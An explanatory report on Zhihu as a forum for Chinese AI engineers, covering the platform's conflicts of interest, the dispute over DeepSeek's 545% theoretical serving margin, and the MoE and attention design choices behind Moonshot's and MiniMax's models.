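# Technical commentary by Chinese AI researchers and lab engineers on Zhihu

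## How Zhihu works and why AI engineers post there

Zhihu is a Chinese question-and-answer website, often compared to Quora, where people who build large language models (the technology behind chatbots) explain and argue about their work. Engineers at Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax write about their own systems, while academics and hobbyists discuss systems from any company, often within days of a release. Some posts include details about design or cost that are hard to find elsewhere, but others are guesswork, and readers need some knowledge of the site to tell them apart.

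Zhou Yuan and two co-founders launched Zhihu in January 2011. Its shares have traded in New York since March 2021 and in Hong Kong since April 2022. At first most newcomers needed an invitation, and the founders wanted an audience of experts, so specialists had a reason to be on Zhihu well before language models made the news. By the early 2020s the company had turned towards the mass market. By 2024 its AI search tool, Zhida, ran on Zhihaitu, a model the company had built with the start-up ModelBest, according to TechNode's *China's Zhihu introduces AI tool to respond to users' questions* (2024). DeepSeek published its first Zhihu article, on the cost of serving its models, in early 2025.

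### How a discussion forms

A technical discussion usually starts with a question, often of the form "How do you assess model X?" Anyone with an account can answer. Readers can like, save, share and comment on answers, and they can invite particular users to reply, according to Tindall's *What is Zhihu, aka the Chinese Quora*. An invitation can bring a question about a model to someone who worked on it. Answers compete for votes on a single page, so those from engineers at rival companies can appear together. A writer with more to say than the question calls for can publish a stand-alone article instead.

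Votes reflect what readers liked, which may not be correct. Most questions get few answers, while a small minority get a great many. Most answers come from a large pool of people who rarely post. This makes technical claims harder to judge, because the person who knows most may have answered only once and left no track record.

AI engineers post on Zhihu partly because X is inaccessible in mainland China and LinkedIn stopped operating there in 2023. In *Zhihu, a Quora-like Q&A platform, bets on AI search*, Cao (2025) interviewed Zhihu's finance chief, Wang Han, who wants the site to become the Chinese equivalent of both. Staff at Chinese laboratories do use X. Around 30 accounts there belong to people who say they currently work at Moonshot, including two co-founders, and Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) partly credits such researchers for the popularity of open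 models. But they are mostly talking to foreigners. An engineer who wants to persuade or hire other engineers in Beijing does better to write in Chinese on a site they can open.

WeChat, the messaging app on which many Chinese organisations also publish articles, would serve that purpose too. But according to Nanjing Marketing Group's *Zhihu user demographics*, posts on WeChat and other phone-first platforms rarely turn up in search engines such as Baidu, while Zhihu posts do. The agency places clients' articles on Zhihu and has an interest in praising it, though anyone with a search engine can check this claim. GitHub hosts code, and discussion there tends to be tied to a particular project, so it doesn't suit an essay on why a laboratory abandoned a design.

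### How many experts?

The running totals Zhihu reports cover every subject on the site, so they don't show how many AI specialists write there. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), published in August, reports about 993 million pieces of content, up 9% from a year earlier, and 81.5 million cumulative content creators. The content total has since passed one billion, according to 东方财富网's *知乎周源回应间接投资DeepSeek* (2026), a report on the third-quarter results.

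Zhihu made more specific claims about AI on an earnings call in November 2025, where an AI agent standing in for the chief executive read out the figures. According to the transcript, StatementDog's *Zhihu Inc (ZH) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), professional AI content had grown by more than 30% in a year, and the site had 3.56 million "proficient creators" in science and AI and 16 million "continuous learners". These are Zhihu's own categories, and it did not define "proficient" in its prepared remarks. The 3.56 million includes creators in science as well as AI, and is not a count of working AI researchers.

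Later claims have the same weakness. *知乎2026Q3实现营收6.59亿元* (杨, 2026) relays company figures showing that long articles on AI rose 300% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and that the number of creators from other fields who joined AI discussions rose 172%, but it gives no starting number for either. In *Zhihu does knowledge sharing*, an outside commentary on the first quarter of 2026, Young quotes the company on a "substantial cohort of core experts from top-tier labs" and remarks on how few numbers it gave about its new initiatives. Young's explanation for Zhihu's interest in these experts seems right. Chatbots now answer routine questions, so Zhihu wants people who know things that chatbots have not yet absorbed.

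### Names, badges and employers

Zhihu ended anonymous posting in July 2023, though older anonymous posts stayed up. New answers appear under an account name, which can be a pseudonym. In April 2026, Zhihu Frontier's *From DeepSeek V4 to Kimi K2.6* excerpted eight contributors for English readers, including "toyama nao", "rwfs" and a user named after a Pokémon. Readers can judge a long-running pseudonymous account by its earlier tests and predictions, but they cannot tell from the pseudonym who employs the writer.

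Zhihu's verification badges give readers some evidence of an author's expertise. In the first half of 2026 Zhihu added two categories to its verification system, one for achievements in professional competitions and scientific research and one for open-source technology projects. Outsiders can often check such achievements against a public record. But a badge covers a person's past work, not the accuracy of a particular answer. Someone who maintains a well-known piece of software is an authority on that software but may have no special knowledge of what a rival spent on training.

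Employees who write about their own products are a harder problem because they are the best informed and the least neutral. A model's designer knows which experiments failed, but also has an employer with something to sell and secrets to keep. On the November 2025 call, Zhihu cited an exchange between MiniMax and Moonshot over efficient attention (ways for a model to process earlier text using less computation) as a sign that AI innovations are "first interpreted, validated, and shared" on its site. "Interpreted" is fair, but validation requires someone outside the company that built the model to run it or repeat the experiment.

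Zhihu also carries AI-generated text. The company allows AI-assisted writing and supplies tools for it, including headline generation and fact checking. According to StatementDog's transcript, adoption of the new tools was above 20% by the end of September 2025. Zhihu has since done more to disclose and identify AI-generated content, and it uses a language model to help assess the quality and credibility of posts. It gives no error rates for these measures, so it is hard to know how much machine-written analysis gets through.

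Posts on Zhihu are subject to Chinese content rules. In March 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had app stores remove Zhihu for seven days over alleged illegal content and weak monitoring, and in December 2021 the regulator's Beijing branch ordered the company to correct its practices. Zhihu therefore has good reason to take down posts that might cause trouble. This probably has little effect on articles about memory use and more on articles about chip smuggling or government policy, but readers cannot see what is missing.

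### Who pays Zhihu

In the first half of 2026, Zhihu earned 1.34 billion yuan, 61.7% of it from paid content and related rights and 29.1% from marketing services. The remaining 9.2% included the first income from "expert data solutions", which the company sells to developers of AI models. Some of the firms discussed on Zhihu are therefore potential customers, and others already advertise there. Advertisers named on the November 2025 call included Huawei and iFlyTek, which both make language models.

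That month Zhihu also launched a service that helps brands improve how they appear in AI-generated answers, and it promotes the service by citing its own high citation rate. This gives companies a motive to place favourable text on Zhihu for chatbots to pick up, even if few people read it. *知乎砸15亿元布局AI，还投资了DeepSeek* (毕, 2026) reports that the value of Zhihu's data deals for "AI content assets" rose more than fivefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and that Zhihu is working with Alibaba's Qwen on how chatbot answers retrieve and cite its content.

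Zhihu's most direct conflict of interest concerns DeepSeek. In September 2026, Zhihu announced that it would commit 1.5 billion yuan, about 35% of its cash and short-term investments, to a private equity fund. In November it disclosed that the fund had acquired a low-single-digit percentage of DeepSeek. TechNode's *Zhihu discloses indirect investment in DeepSeek through fund* (2026) reports that Zhihu holds less than 30% of the fund and has not published its effective share of DeepSeek. If the fund owned 3% of DeepSeek, Zhihu's share would be less than 0.9%. Such a stake would be small, and the investment is not evidence that Zhihu favours DeepSeek in its rankings. It also came too late to influence what the site promoted in 2025, although Zhihu was already using DeepSeek's R1 model in its search tool that year.

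### How posts reach English readers

Zhihu Frontier, a newsletter and X account under the company's name, publishes English digests of popular answers with links to the Chinese originals. The X account also carries more specialised material, such as *DeepSeek-V4 RoPE Design In-Depth Analysis* (Zhihu Frontier, 2026), which covers how that model keeps track of word order. Laboratory staff also argue their own case in English on X. Independent translators work on Chinese AI writing more broadly. The best known is probably Jeffrey Ding, whose ChinAI newsletter is based on the premise that much of the expertise on Chinese AI is in Chinese.

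The issue of 27 April 2026 shows how a digest loses information. In one heading, DeepSeek's V4 model reclaims "coding leadership", but in the excerpt below it, V4 only leads other Chinese models and narrows the gap to Anthropic's Claude Opus. Another excerpt gives the cost of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as rising from 21 to 27, with no unit. A third describes V4 as delayed for months, although the issue leads with V4's release. The writer presumably posted before the launch, but the digest doesn't date the answers. A reader who followed the link and could read Chinese would not be misled.

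The editors' selection matters at least as much. The seven topics in that issue were five new models, the effort to reduce dependence on Nvidia's software, and a change in Xiaomi's prices. Model releases, AI agents, robots, chips and business models recur in the titles of twelve Zhihu Frontier issues from January to April 2026, and DeepSeek appears in five of them. Safety clearly comes up in only one, which mentions concern over a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) of Google's Gemma 4. These titles show what the editors chose for foreign readers, and safety may well get more attention on the Chinese site.

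### The technical ideas behind the posts

A language model reads and writes tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. Every token passes through a stack of layers, and a typical layer has two parts. The first is attention, which compares the token with earlier ones to find what is relevant to it. Full attention, the standard form, compares every token with every earlier one, so a text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 comparisons, or half a million for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000. Efficient attention reduces this computation, either by compressing earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory (linear attention) or by comparing each token with only selected earlier ones (sparse attention). The second part processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, it contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. For example,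 Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model in the April digest, has 35 billion parameters in total, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token, as its name indicates.

Running a model has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the active parameters from memory again for each step, so memory speed usually limits how fast it runs. To avoid repeating work, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. This store is called the KV cache, and many arguments about attention are about how much memory it takes. In a model with 60 layers whose keys and values hold 1,024 numbers each, at two bytes per number, each token needs 2 × 60 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about a quarter of a megabyte. A conversation of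 100,000 tokens then needs about 25 gigabytes.

Expert parallelism (EP) spreads the experts of an MoE model over many chips. If a layer has 256 experts and uses 8 for each token, a single chip handling 100 tokens at a time must fetch nearly all the experts from memory, and each expert processes only about three tokens. If the experts are instead spread over 32 chips, 8 to a chip, and 10,000 tokens from many users are pooled, each expert processes about 312 tokens every time its chip fetches it. A company with many simultaneous users can therefore serve a large MoE model far more cheaply per token than someone running it on a single machine. However, tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts and back at every MoE layer, and one overloaded expert can delay all the others.

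## DeepSeek's published serving costs and the dispute over them

On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek opened an official Zhihu account and published "DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview" there. The article described how the company ran its two main models, V3 and the reasoning model R1, and gave traffic and cost figures for a single day. AI companies rarely disclose such numbers. The most striking was a theoretical profit equal to 545% of cost. Huanqiu's *DeepSeek知乎披露开源周数据 理论利润率达545%* called the article exclusive to Zhihu, but DeepSeek also announced the figures on X that day, and its GitHub page for such releases, *open infra index* (2025), links to an English version as well as the Chinese one.

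The article came at the end of a week in which DeepSeek released much of the software behind its service. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reported nearly 600 comments and more than 5,000 likes. The reactions that news outlets picked out were admiring. One Zhihu user wanted computing power to become as cheap as hydroelectricity and thought DeepSeek had taken a big step towards that. "刘聪NPL", an algorithm engineer whom Zhihu recognises for answers about large language models, had written earlier that week that DeepSeek mattered as much as OpenAI. This praise does little to help a reader decide whether to believe the figures.

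### How the system keeps its chips busy

DeepSeek wanted the system to produce more tokens per machine and reduce users' waiting time. Its main method was expert parallelism across many machines, and its other two methods deal with problems that this creates.

One problem is that chips generate no revenue while they wait for tokens to travel between machines. DeepSeek therefore splits each batch of requests in two, and the chips work on one half while the other is travelling. Suppose each half needs one millisecond of computing and one of travel per layer. Handling the halves in turn takes four milliseconds, but overlapping them takes about two. Overlapping helps less if travel takes much longer than computing, because the chips finish their work and still have to wait.

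The other problem is uneven work. The machines share the experts, but each group of chips runs attention for its own users, so a group that gets several very long conversations can delay the rest. A chip with a heavily used expert can do the same. DeepSeek uses load balancers to spread requests and expert work more evenly, and had released the code for one of them, EPLB, earlier that week.

When a new prompt begins with text that the system has already processed, the system can also save computation by reading the stored KV cache from disk. That happened for 56.3% of input tokens on the day in question, and DeepSeek charges about a quarter of the normal input price for such tokens.

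### The arithmetic

The figures cover the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 nodes, each a server with eight Nvidia H800 chips (a less powerful chip than those available to its American rivals). It assumed a rent of $2 per chip per hour, which gives:

226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072

In that time the system processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists the R1 prices that DeepSeek applied to all of them. The 342 billion input tokens found in the cache, at $0.14 per million, bring in $47,880. The other 266 billion, at $0.55, bring in $146,300. Output, at $2.19, brings in $367,920, almost two-thirds of the total. The sum is $562,100, which is $73 more than DeepSeek's own figure of $562,027, and rounding in the token counts easily explains the difference.

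Subtracting the cost leaves $474,955, which is 545% of cost, or about 85% of revenue. Most businesses quote margins as a share of revenue, which cannot exceed 100%, so the 545% sounds more extraordinary than it is, though an 85% margin would still be very high.

The speeds DeepSeek reported are consistent with the same totals. It gave 73,700 input tokens per second for a node doing prefill and 14,800 output tokens per second for a node doing decode. At those rates, the day's input would occupy about 95 nodes and its output about 131, or 227 in total, almost exactly the reported average. (The sum only works if the input rate counts cached tokens, so a node processes new text at less than half that rate.) The match makes a careless mistake unlikely, but it doesn't independently confirm the figures, since DeepSeek may have derived the speeds from the totals.

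The $562,027 was a theoretical figure for the day's revenue. DeepSeek wrote that its actual revenue was "substantially lower" because V3 cost customers much less than R1, the website and app were free, and prices fell at night. The night discounts were new and went as high as 75%. DeepSeek needed about 15% of the theoretical sum to cover the $87,072 in rent, so it could have given away most of its tokens and still broken even on rent. It did not publish its actual revenue, so it may also have made a loss.

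Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* raises two further objections. The cost figure seems to leave out research and training, and many users would have gone elsewhere if DeepSeek had charged them all R1 prices. Both seem right. The second matters more here because it undermines the calculation even if research and training are excluded. Large traffic makes expert parallelism cheap, and the traffic was so large partly because so much of it was free.

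### You Yang's estimate

The best-known critic of DeepSeek's economics was You Yang, the founder of Luchen Technology, a company that rents out computing power. Luchen had begun selling access to R1 in early February 2025, so he had practical experience of the business and a commercial interest in the dispute.

Soon after R1 came out, and before DeepSeek published its figures, You estimated what it would cost another company to offer the model. According to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, the calculation was for a company that sells 100 billion output tokens a day at 16 yuan per million, which brings in 1.6 million yuan a day, or 48 million a month. By You's estimate, this would require about 4,000 machines with H800 chips, at a monthly cost of 450 million yuan. The company would lose about 400 million yuan a month, and more users would increase the loss.

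The disagreement comes mainly from how much work each machine does, not from You's rent assumption. At 450 million yuan a month for 4,000 machines, each machine costs 112,500 yuan a month, or about $2.70 per chip per hour if it has eight chips. That is only a third more than DeepSeek assumed. But You's figure of 100 billion tokens a day works out to about 290 tokens per second per machine, while DeepSeek reported 14,800 for a decoding node, about 50 times as many. A fairer comparison averages DeepSeek's output over all its nodes, including those that only read prompts, because You's machines presumably had to both read prompts and generate text. That average is about 8,600 tokens per second per node, still 30 times You's figure.

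A gap that large probably reflects two different ways of running the model. DeepSeek's users each received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so a decoding node was writing about 700 answers at once, and the whole system more than 90,000. A newcomer with a few hundred users cannot fill batches that large, however good its engineers are. But You's estimate was for a company selling 100 billion output tokens a day, about 60% of DeepSeek's volume. That company would have plenty of requests to batch, so 290 tokens per second looks far too low.

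Luchen's publicity also makes the estimate look pessimistic. The company had built its R1 service with Huawei on Ascend 910B chips, and cnyes reported that a cluster of Huawei servers could handle nearly 200 simultaneous users of the full model. If each user received 20 tokens per second, the cluster would produce about 4,000 tokens per second. With fewer than 14 servers, that would be more per server than You expected from H800 machines. The comparison is loose because the advertised figure may assume slower answers.

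### Paying for idle machines

You's reply to the Zhihu article was stronger than the original estimate. He argued that DeepSeek's figures described machines kept busy by its own app and website, whereas a company that sells access to other businesses must be ready for sudden surges. He said a stable service needs five times the computing power in reserve.

It isn't clear whether that means five times as many machines in total or five times as many in addition, which would make six times the original number. The cost under either reading can be compared with DeepSeek's theoretical revenue. For comparison, the table also includes two milder cases, one in which DeepSeek paid all day for the 278 nodes it used at its peak and one in which chips cost twice as much to rent.

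| Assumption | Cost per day | Profit as share of cost | Profit as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | $87,072 | 545% | 85% |
| 278 nodes all day | $106,752 | 426% | 81% |
| Rent of $4 per chip-hour | $174,144 | 223% | 69% |
| Five times the computing power | $435,360 | 29% | 23% |
| Six times the computing power | $522,432 | 8% | 7% |

So even under You's assumptions, the service would make a profit if every token sold at the full R1 price. With five times the machines, an average discount of 23% would eliminate the profit, and with six times, an average discount of 7% would. Resellers in early 2025 could hardly charge full price, because they were competing with a free app from the company that made the model.

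You's reserve of five times reflects a real cost, but the exact multiple would vary a great deal from company to company. DeepSeek's peak was only 23% above its average, which suggests that a very large service has fairly smooth demand. A small service with a few big customers has a harder time, because a single customer starting a large job can multiply its traffic.

You also attacked the widely repeated claim that DeepSeek had trained V3 for $5.58 million. That sum paid for one experiment, he said, and developing a leading model might take dozens. He was right that the figure is not the cost of developing V3. But DeepSeek's technical report had already limited it to the final training run and excluded earlier research, so the complaint applies better to people who quoted the number than to DeepSeek. Pandaily, for example, put it at 1% to 5% of the cost of "similar products". Huanqiu presented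 the open-source week as an answer to Western suspicions that DeepSeek had understated its training costs, but efficient published code only makes low costs more believable and can't show how much the company spent.

### Luchen withdraws

On 1 March, the day DeepSeek's article appeared, Luchen announced on its website that it would end its DeepSeek service within a week and refund unused balances. It gave no reason, but TechNode reports that insiders blamed high operating costs in comments that Sina Tech published on Weibo. Luchen had presumably decided to stop before it saw DeepSeek's numbers, although TechNode places the withdrawal "just days after" DeepSeek disclosed them.

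The withdrawal is therefore decent evidence that Luchen was losing money on R1, but it does little to undermine DeepSeek's figures. Luchen was a company with revenue of 77 million yuan in 2024, and it had run the service for less than a month, on Huawei chips. DeepSeek had only just released the tools that made its own service efficient, and these were written for Nvidia chips and would not have run on Huawei's without further work.

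DeepSeek's supporters heavily criticised You's posts, and he deleted them and apologised publicly. An apology under such pressure is weak evidence that he had found a mistake in his calculations, and deleting the posts made it harder for others to check for one.

It is also unclear how much of this argument happened on Zhihu. DeepSeek's article and the comments beneath it were posted there, but the reports place Luchen's notice on its own site and the insiders' account on Weibo, and unwire.hk says only that You posted on "a social platform". The episode shows that a laboratory chose Zhihu for an important technical disclosure, but it is weaker evidence that competitors check each other's numbers there.

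### SiliconFlow's accounts

You's critique conflated two questions: whether a machine could produce tokens as fast as DeepSeek said, and whether a company could make money by reselling them. Better evidence on the second came in 2026, when SiliconFlow filed to list its shares in Hong Kong. SiliconFlow rents computing power and sells access to open models, including DeepSeek's. According to chinaaidispatch's *The Toll Booth*, SiliconFlow's founder, Yuan Jinhui, was the first to get R1 and V3 running on Huawei's Ascend chips, the same family Luchen used. SiliconFlow stayed in the business and became the largest independent seller of tokens in China.

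It did so at a loss. The prospectus gives revenue of 55.3 million yuan for 2025 against direct costs of 68.6 million, a gross margin of −24%. Installing software on customers' own machines, a profitable sideline, raised that overall margin. The main business, the public cloud, took in 29.3 million yuan and cost 64.1 million to run, a gross margin of −119%, compared with −272% in 2024.

About half of SiliconFlow's cloud revenue came from dedicated instances, where a customer reserves computing capacity for its own use, so the newsletter is not quite right to treat the −119% as the loss on selling tokens. The figure also excludes 54.2 million yuan in computing costs for free vouchers used by people who had never paid, which SiliconFlow recorded as marketing. With that included, the company spent about four yuan for every yuan its cloud earned.

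Low prices and free use explain much of the loss. SiliconFlow's pay-as-you-go token service had about 716,000 customers in 2025 and brought in 14.3 million yuan, or 20 yuan per customer. Average daily traffic was 47.8 billion tokens in December 2024 and 163.1 billion in December 2025. If traffic stayed between those levels throughout 2025, the public cloud earned between 0.5 and 1.7 yuan per million tokens. DeepSeek's theoretical revenue is about 5.2 yuan per million tokens, counting input and output together.

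SiliconFlow's costs were also higher. On the same assumption, and counting the free vouchers, it spent between 2 and 7 yuan per million tokens, compared with about 0.8 for DeepSeek's rental figure. The comparison is rough because SiliconFlow's costs include some staff and other expenses, and it was selling many different models. But its mix of models is also a reason to expect higher costs, because requests for one model cannot fill a batch for another. By 2026 it had supported more than 170 models, on several kinds of chip. Its traffic across all of them averaged 578.5 billion tokens a day in April 2026, while DeepSeek had handled 776 billion on one day in February 2025 with two models.

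SiliconFlow's plans also lend some support to You's point about idle machines. The company tells investors that it wants to replace some fixed rents, which it pays regardless of traffic, with deals in which it pays for what it uses or shares its revenue. It would have little reason to seek such terms if its machines were always full.

None of this supports the estimate of 290 tokens per second. SiliconFlow's margins don't show how fast DeepSeek's machines ran, because even a fast service loses money if it gives most of its output away. The prospectus attributes part of the improvement since 2024 to producing more tokens from the same computing power, which suggests that resellers had been running well below what the hardware allowed. A competitor, PPLabs, came closer to covering its costs. The Bamboo Works reports that the gross margin of its AI cloud business rose from −95.1% in 2024 to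 −10.7% in 2025. Margins improved at both companies, but SiliconFlow's cloud grew so fast that its gross loss still rose, from 2.9 million yuan in 2024 to 34.8 million in 2025.

DeepSeek also has trouble with peak demand. In early 2025 it cut prices at night to attract traffic when its machines were less busy. In the summer of 2026 it told developers it would double its prices during the busiest hours, which fall in the Beijing working day.

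## Engineers at Moonshot and MiniMax explain their model designs

In July 2025 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an MoE model with about a trillion parameters, and readers soon noticed how closely its configuration followed DeepSeek-V3's. Shaowei Liu, an infrastructure engineer at Moonshot, explained the resemblance in a Zhihu answer that month. Liu cites DeepSeek's article on its inference system and assumes that K2 will run in much the same way, with its experts spread over many chips. Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, produced the English translation, so the exact wording may be unreliable.

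### Why Kimi K2 resembles DeepSeek-V3

Liu said that before training K2, Moonshot tried many alternative architectures in scaling experiments, which use small models to predict how a large one will perform. The best of them only matched DeepSeek-V3's design. K2 was already making big changes to the number of parameters and the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training), and Moonshot did not want to add an unproven architecture just to be different. It kept DeepSeek's structure and looked for settings that would lower the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, without raising costs. Liu described Moonshot as a small company and said DeepSeek-V3 was already about as expensive a model as it could afford.

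Employees have little reason to invent an admission like this, so it is probably true. But Liu works on infrastructure and joked that colleagues in pre-training might have corrections. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), came out later that month. Its architecture section gives no results for the rejected designs, so outsiders can't tell how good they were.

Liu listed four changes from DeepSeek-V3. K2 has 384 experts per layer instead of 256, though both models use eight for each token. It has 64 attention heads instead of 128 (a head is one of several copies of attention that run side by side in a layer). Only its first layer is dense, meaning one ordinary network handles every token, whereas DeepSeek-V3 starts with three dense layers. K2's router can pick any eight experts, while DeepSeek-V3's router first narrows the choice to certain groups.

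The first two changes are linked, because the extra experts improve the model and the smaller number of heads offsets the load they add. Liu compared the two models with their experts spread over 128 chips. Each chip then holds two of DeepSeek-V3's experts or three of K2's, plus a shared expert that processes every token. With the additional expert, a chip reads about 2.5 GB more at each decoding step. The dimensions in the report give a similar figure. An expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters in total, and the chip holds one extra expert in each of about 60 layers. At one byte per parameter, that comes to about 2.6 GB.

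Halving the number of attention heads removes about 5 billion of the 10 billion parameters in the attention layers' main matrices. Every chip keeps its own copy of these matrices, so each one saves the full 5 GB.

| Weights each chip reads per decoding step | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.5 GB | 10 GB |
| Attention | 10 GB | 5 GB |
| Total | 17.5 GB | 15 GB |

The result depends heavily on the number of chips. K2 has 128 more experts per layer than DeepSeek-V3, so with 64 chips, each chip holds two extra experts per layer, and the added 5 GB cancels the saving. With 32 chips, each chip holds four extra, and K2 has to read 5 GB more than DeepSeek-V3. The change that makes Moonshot's own service faster would therefore slow down large batches on a small cluster. Liu warned readers not to copy the settings blindly, since the estimates assumed Moonshot's type of chip.

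This comparison seems to conflict with another passage in the translation, where Liu wrote that K2 dropped expert groups because Moonshot spreads its experts so widely that each device holds at most one. Groups help to even out the work only when a device holds several experts. In the comparison, each of the 128 chips holds three experts plus the shared one, and K2 would need at least 384 chips to have one expert on each. Liu picked 128 because it divides both 256 and 384, so it may just be a convenient number for the example, with the real service running on more chips. The conflict could also come from a translation error.

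Moonshot's report supports the two main changes. In small controlled experiments, adding experts while still using eight per token consistently lowered the loss. A model using one in eight of its experts needed 1.69 times as much training computation to reach the same loss as a model using one in 48, as K2 does. But DeepSeek-V3 already uses one in 32, and a model with that ratio needed only 1.15 times as much computation as one with K2's, so the change from DeepSeek-V3's ratio saves about 13%.

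Doubling the number of heads lowered the loss by 0.5% to 1.2%. For a text of 128,000 tokens, going from 64 heads to 128 raised the computation needed to run the model by 83%. Liu was right that cutting the heads lowers quality only slightly. Liu also called this drop in quality tiny compared with the gain from more experts. That comparison is harder to check because the report measures one effect in loss and the other in computation.

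### Why MiniMax M2 went back to full attention

MiniMax had been more adventurous. Its MiniMax-Text-01 model combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, and the hybrids that it tested in *MiniMax-01* (2025) had a full attention layer only every eight layers. But M2, which followed in October 2025, used full attention throughout. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, gave the reasons late that month in a Zhihu answer, which MiniMax also published in English as *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

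Sun's main reason was that MiniMax couldn't reliably measure how much efficient attention reduced quality. Its small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, such as MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to combine several facts, such as finding a project's manager on one page of a long document and that person's office on another. MiniMax built substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. Sun did not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or whether the hybrid had other undiscovered weaknesses.

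The harder the task, the more computing researchers need to distinguish a real difference between designs from noise, and some faults appear only in large models. Sun said that M1, an earlier MiniMax model, had serious problems with numerical precision during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Findings can also change with the training data, so an experiment repeated a month later may produce the opposite result.

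Immature software was another obstacle, though Sun thought the problems were solvable. Sun wrote that linear attention in theory becomes more efficient than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but in practice it was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic. MiniMax also still had to make it work with prefix caching (the reuse of stored prompt openings) and with speculative decoding, which drafts several tokens with little compute and has the full model check them together.

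Few people could have known more about M2's design, but the post contains no scores or tables. The experiment it describes in most detail tested another method, sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend to only a fixed number of recent tokens. MiniMax had accidentally left code for this method in M2's public release, and people asked why the final model didn't use it. Sun replied that MiniMax had further trained a full-attention model with sliding windows in part of the network, and that performance fell noticeably as texts grew longer. According to Sun, this happened because the attention heads that retrieve earlier information form early in training, and later training can hardly change them.

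Many readers took the post as a verdict on efficient attention in general. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025) wrote that within days people online were convinced the idea was dead, and objected that MiniMax had not said so. tscholak's team was building hybrid models and so had a stake, but the objection is correct. Sun wrote that MiniMax was still working on efficient attention and expected its benefits to grow as texts got longer.

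### Moonshot's opposite result

Moonshot's most substantial reply was a paper, *Kimi Linear*, which appeared on 30 October. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a hybrid model with three linear attention layers for every full attention layer. It had 48 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token. The hybrid did better on every task they evaluated than a version with only full attention trained in the same way. It also used up to 75% less KV cache, as expected when three layers in four keep no growing cache, and decoded up to six times faster at one million tokens.

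Liu co-wrote the paper. The full attention in its comparison was multi-head latent attention (MLA), the compressed form that K2 took from DeepSeek-V3. About three months after the Zhihu answer about K2, Moonshot had found an alternative that beat DeepSeek's attention, at least in a smaller model.

MiniMax's linear attention and Moonshot's are less alike than the shared name suggests. In both, the fixed-size memory is a table *S*, where each token's key *k* works like an address for its value *v*. Lightning Attention, as *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) defines it, updates the table like this (with rows and columns swapped to match the next formula):

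*S* ← γ*S* + *kv*ᵀ

The constant γ is a little below one, so old entries fade at a fixed rate. Suppose a program sets *x* to 3 and, 50 tokens later, sets it to 7. If γ is 0.99, the 3 has faded to about 1.8 by then. Both entries have the same key, so looking up *x* gives 7 + 1.8 = 8.8.

Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), avoids this by removing what the table already holds for a key before writing the new value. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, breaks the update into steps that amount to:

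*S* ← Diag(α)*S*
*S* ← *S* + β*k*(*v* − *S*ᵀ*k*)ᵀ

In the first line, α is a list of fading rates, one for each row of the table. The model sets new rates for every token, so it can keep some information for a long time and drop the rest quickly. The second line replaces the old value, and β controls how completely. With β at 1 and a key of length one, looking up *x* gives exactly 7. Real values are long vectors and keys overlap, so the table still blurs information once it has stored enough, which is why the hybrid keeps some full attention.

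So MiniMax's trouble with Lightning Attention is weak evidence about KDA. MiniMax's early hybrids also used full attention in only one layer in eight, compared with one in four at Moonshot. Moonshot trained its model as a hybrid from the start, while MiniMax converted an existing model for its sliding-window experiment.

But the paper couldn't refute Sun's main worry that hybrids look fine in modest experiments and show their weaknesses later. *Kimi Linear* compared models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while M2 had three times as many active parameters and was trained on 29.2 trillion. Both companies could be right, since Moonshot had shown that one hybrid could win a controlled comparison, and Sun doubted that such comparisons justified the risk of using a hybrid in a flagship model.

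### MiniMax's numbers

About seven months after Sun's post, MiniMax published detailed results in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), which compares full attention with a sliding-window hybrid at M2's full size. The first four rows below are results from before fine-tuning, and the rest are from after it.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
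| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating a rare language from reference material in the prompt (MTOB) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Telecom customer service (τ²-Bench) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Retail customer service (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 23.1 | 27.2 |

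These results support what Sun said about benchmarks. Anyone who tested only exam questions and texts of up to 32,000 tokens would have thought the hybrid performed as well as full attention. The results after fine-tuning are more mixed, and some differences are tiny. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, full attention scored 1.9 points higher, a difference of two questions out of 103.

However, the tables cover only sliding windows. The report repeats that the Lightning Attention hybrid fell behind in multi-hop reasoning but gives no scores for this, so the main claim in Sun's post is still supported only by MiniMax's own statements.

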